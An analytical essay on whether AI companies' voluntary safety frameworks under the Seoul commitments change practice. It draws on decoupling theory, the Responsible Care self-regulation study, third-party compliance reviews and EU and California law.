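Optimists argue that once a framework is published, an engineer can cite it when a manager wants to skip a test, a customer can ask about it before signing a contract, and a journalist can report any breach. The company also has to assign someone to carry it out. That person hires staff, writes procedures and schedules meetings, and much of this work continues after the executives who made the promise have left.

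There is some evidence that formal changes can lead to real ones. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of research on organisations, cites a 1992 study by Lauren Edelman of employment equity laws. Organisations first changed their structures and later their practice, even though they had a lot of influence over what counted as compliance. But they were responding to a law, so the study is weaker evidence that a voluntary promise would change practice.

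The main objection is that people can enforce a promise only if they can tell when the company has broken it. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve published frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. An engineer can't do much to enforce a rule worded that way. Safety posts may also last longer than written rules. Naver set up a permanent safety centre in 2026, a few months before it dropped its only prohibition on release.

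### How a framework could take the place of practice

The pessimistic argument is older. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many policies and departments because society expects them to, whether or not these help with the work. When the official rules get in the way of the work, an organisation can keep the rules on paper and do the work differently, which they called *decoupling*. Such an organisation keeps its goals vague, avoids collecting data on results and makes inspection a formality. One of their examples is a hospital that tries to ignore information on how many patients it cures.

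Applied to safety frameworks, the argument runs as follows:

1. A company gains most of the reputation for safety when it publishes its framework.
2. Following the framework costs money and may delay a launch.
3. Outsiders rarely check whether the company follows it.
4. The company can therefore keep the reputation without doing the work.

Meyer and Rowan thought that outsiders often go along with this, because boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to inspect. A government that has celebrated a list of signatories has some reason not to check closely what the signatories did afterwards.

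However, this shows only that a company *can* neglect the work. Meyer and Rowan thought that people who publicly commit to a policy often also commit to "making things work out backstage", and they did not regard decoupling as fraud. Amazon published test results that reflected poorly on its models, which is hard to explain if it wanted only the reputation.

The argument also fits poorly with the fact that some companies published nothing. If a framework improved a company's reputation with little effort, all fourteen smaller signatories should have written one, but by December 2025 METR had accepted frameworks from only six. Perhaps the others had already earned most of the credit they expected by signing the Seoul commitments. In that case the decoupling came earlier, between signing and publishing.

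### Why companies imitate each other

Imitation is a separate question from decoupling. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) described three processes that make organisations in the same field so similar. In Boxenbaum and Jonsson's account, *coercive* pressure comes from governments and others with power over an organisation. *Mimetic* pressure comes mainly from uncertainty, which leads organisations to copy peers that seem successful or influential. *Normative* pressure comes from ideas about the proper way to do things, which professionals with similar training carry from one organisation to another.

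All three could have affected the Seoul frameworks. Two governments had announced the promise, nobody had much experience measuring severe risks from AI, and METR had advised Amazon and G42. But copying under these conditions isn't a sign of bad faith. A new airline that copies an established airline's maintenance manual may be doing the safest thing it can.

The evidence on imitation is also less settled than the theory's fame suggests. Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out that few studies have tested whether organisations in a field become more alike, and that the answer depends on what researchers measure. In a study of British public organisations, Ashworth and colleagues found that the organisations largely complied with outside pressure but converged much less on common practices. Boxenbaum and Jonsson also found surprisingly little research on how imitation relates to decoupling. Even if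 G42's framework closely resembled Anthropic's, the resemblance alone would not show whether G42 follows it.

### The Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry's reputation suffered badly in the 1980s, above all because of an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and required all its members to adopt it.

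King and Lenox (2000) used the programme to test both arguments in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Optimists expected members to improve faster than other companies, because leading firms could shame the laggards, spread new values and share methods that worked. Pessimists thought membership would shield companies from criticism, so members would improve more slowly.

The programme left a lot to its members' discretion. It required them to keep reducing waste but didn't say by how much, so a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never done so.

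King and Lenox could measure the results because American law requires factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 of these firms as members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and members owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox made two adjustments so that the comparison would be fair:

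- They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of an accidental spill that requires emergency action. That limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
- They estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility of a given size in a given part of the industry, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level. They then averaged these scores for each firm, giving larger facilities more weight.

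Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and in the main analysis they then improved significantly more slowly relative to their sectors. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that controlled for fixed differences between companies, and so relied on firms that joined or left during the period. The effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. The safest reading is that membership didn't help, though the results don't establish that it did harm.

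The industry as a whole still cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. In a loosely similar way, the Seoul text may have influenced companies that didn't sign it, if it did inspire the Chinese industry commitments.

There are other reasons for caution. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The statistical models explained only a small part of the variation between companies. King and Lenox also did not measure accidents or worker safety, where the programme might have done more good.

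### How far the comparison holds

Both schemes let companies set their own targets and judge their own progress, and both offer them a better reputation. Jennifer Nash writes, in a chapter on trade associations' environmental codes, that such codes emerge in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. King and Lenox add that an industry that mainly wants to protect its reputation can work on public perception instead of the underlying problem.

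The Seoul commitments are better designed than Responsible Care in one respect, because each signatory had to write its own framework. Anyone can therefore see that Amazon promised not to release an inadequately protected model and that Cohere made no such promise. Responsible Care gave every member the same code, which King and Lenox thought could act as a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike.

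A bigger difference is that the chemical industry has better data. Nobody publishes a yearly figure for how much each AI company has added to the risk of a biological attack, and nobody could calculate one reliably. A factory also pollutes every day, while a model may cross a dangerous threshold once or never.

The incentives differ too. Cutting waste often saves a chemical company money, yet members still did no better than non-members. An AI company also has commercial reasons to protect its model weights from theft, but it gains very little from withholding a finished product. If the comparison holds, companies will keep their security promises more reliably than their promises to stop.

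King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the self-regulation of American nuclear power, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, less competition, and a government regulator that could punish companies. Twice, the industry association gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge it.

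The chemical industry later moved in that direction. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that third parties verify. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He also writes that the more effective programmes share features such as outside pressure, impartial evaluation and, often, third-party checks. The Seoul commitments have some outside pressure, from groups such as METR and The Midas Project, but little of the rest.

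### Thresholds that never apply

A framework can also fail because it suits a different company. Meyer and Rowan noted that general rules often fit particular cases badly, as when a school has to teach a standard curriculum that is wrong for its pupils. The leading laboratories wrote their thresholds for the most capable models in the world. If a company with weaker models copies those thresholds, its models may never reach them. The rules about safeguards and stopping would then never apply, and the company could comply fully without changing anything.

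This argument is slightly overstated, because a company has to test a model to know that it is below a threshold, and testing can lead to changes even when it is. Amazon strengthened its filters after testing a model, even though the model had officially passed. The argument is stronger against G42, which can use a benchmark shortcut to skip most of that testing.

A better objection is that a company like Zhipu could next year reach a threshold that the leading developers reach this year, so it makes sense to set the rules in advance. But that also gives the company time to revise an inconvenient rule before it applies.

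The more serious problem with copying is that the copied text may omit the risks most specific to the company's own business. A leading laboratory's thresholds may not cover the risks of giving away model weights, for example, or of combining other developers' models.

### What a compliance reviewer would do

Third-party compliance reviews most directly address the pessimists' assumption that nobody checks whether companies follow their frameworks. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management.

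The reviewer first has to turn broad promises into specific things to check. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, a company wants its safety case to stay accurate after release. A safety case is the structured argument that a model is safe enough. The reviewer could check whether the company has named two people to monitor it, reviews possible threats every quarter and holds a meeting after each release. For Amazon, a reviewer could choose several launches at random, ask for the dated record of senior leaders approving the safeguards for each one, and interview the people who ran the tests.

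Finding a reviewer is harder. Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds of firm and find none strong in everything a review needs.

| Possible reviewer | Knowledge of AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Handling of sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
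| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

They suggest combining firms, such as an accounting firm and an evaluation firm. Some of the co-authors work for METR or SaferAI and so have an interest in the answer. They also advise companies to consider reviewers that don't sell them other services, because a firm that wants to keep a client may be too generous. METR's and SaferAI's earlier work on G42's framework would raise a similar worry if either reviewed G42.

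Besides paying the reviewer's fees, which usually rise with the time the work takes, a company needs managers to negotiate the terms and staff to give interviews, and its lawyers may have to oversee which documents the reviewer sees. A company that keeps its records in many places will pay more. Some of these costs stay the same however narrow the review is, so they are a greater burden for a company like Cohere than for Amazon. A review also creates a security risk, because the reviewer may learn where the company's defences are weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

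A review can't make up for a weak framework. A reviewer could confirm that Naver assessed a high-risk service before launching it, as its 2026 framework requires, but Naver would pass even if the assessment had gone badly. Other promises may be too vague to check, such as Cohere's rule against significant regression. Homewood and colleagues accept that in such cases a reviewer may have to report that they can't tell whether the company complied.

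The consequences of a bad result also matter. In the simplest version that Homewood and colleagues propose, the company delays nothing, while in the more demanding versions it postpones certain actions, which could include releasing a model, until it complies in the most important areas. Only the more demanding versions come close to the penalties that King and Lenox thought necessary, and the company would still be imposing those penalties on itself.

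### What European and Californian law add

Laws can impose penalties that companies don't control, but signing the Seoul commitments doesn't make a company subject to either of the two main laws. The special duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to models with systemic risk, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires frameworks only from "large frontier developers".

Amazon is the smaller signatory most likely to come under both, because it is large and describes its newest model as a frontier model. Mistral is an obvious candidate for the European duties if any of its models poses systemic risk. NVIDIA, IBM and Samsung are large enough to interest any regulator, but whether they are covered depends on the models they develop. The same is true of the Chinese companies if they offer their models in Europe. A company that says the Seoul commitments don't apply to it because it has no frontier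 model could make a similar argument here, but a regulator or court could reject it.

The two laws add different requirements to a voluntary promise. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company must give its framework to the AI Office. The Code also requires measurable risk tiers, so phrases such as Amazon's "material uplift" might need to be defined with numbers or clear tests. In the passage METR quotes, SB 53 requires a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, the framework must also cover models the company uses internally, which would help fill a gap in Amazon's.

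SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. That is trivial for Amazon, though a public finding that it had broken its own rules might hurt more. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague rule is harder to break than a precise one. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.
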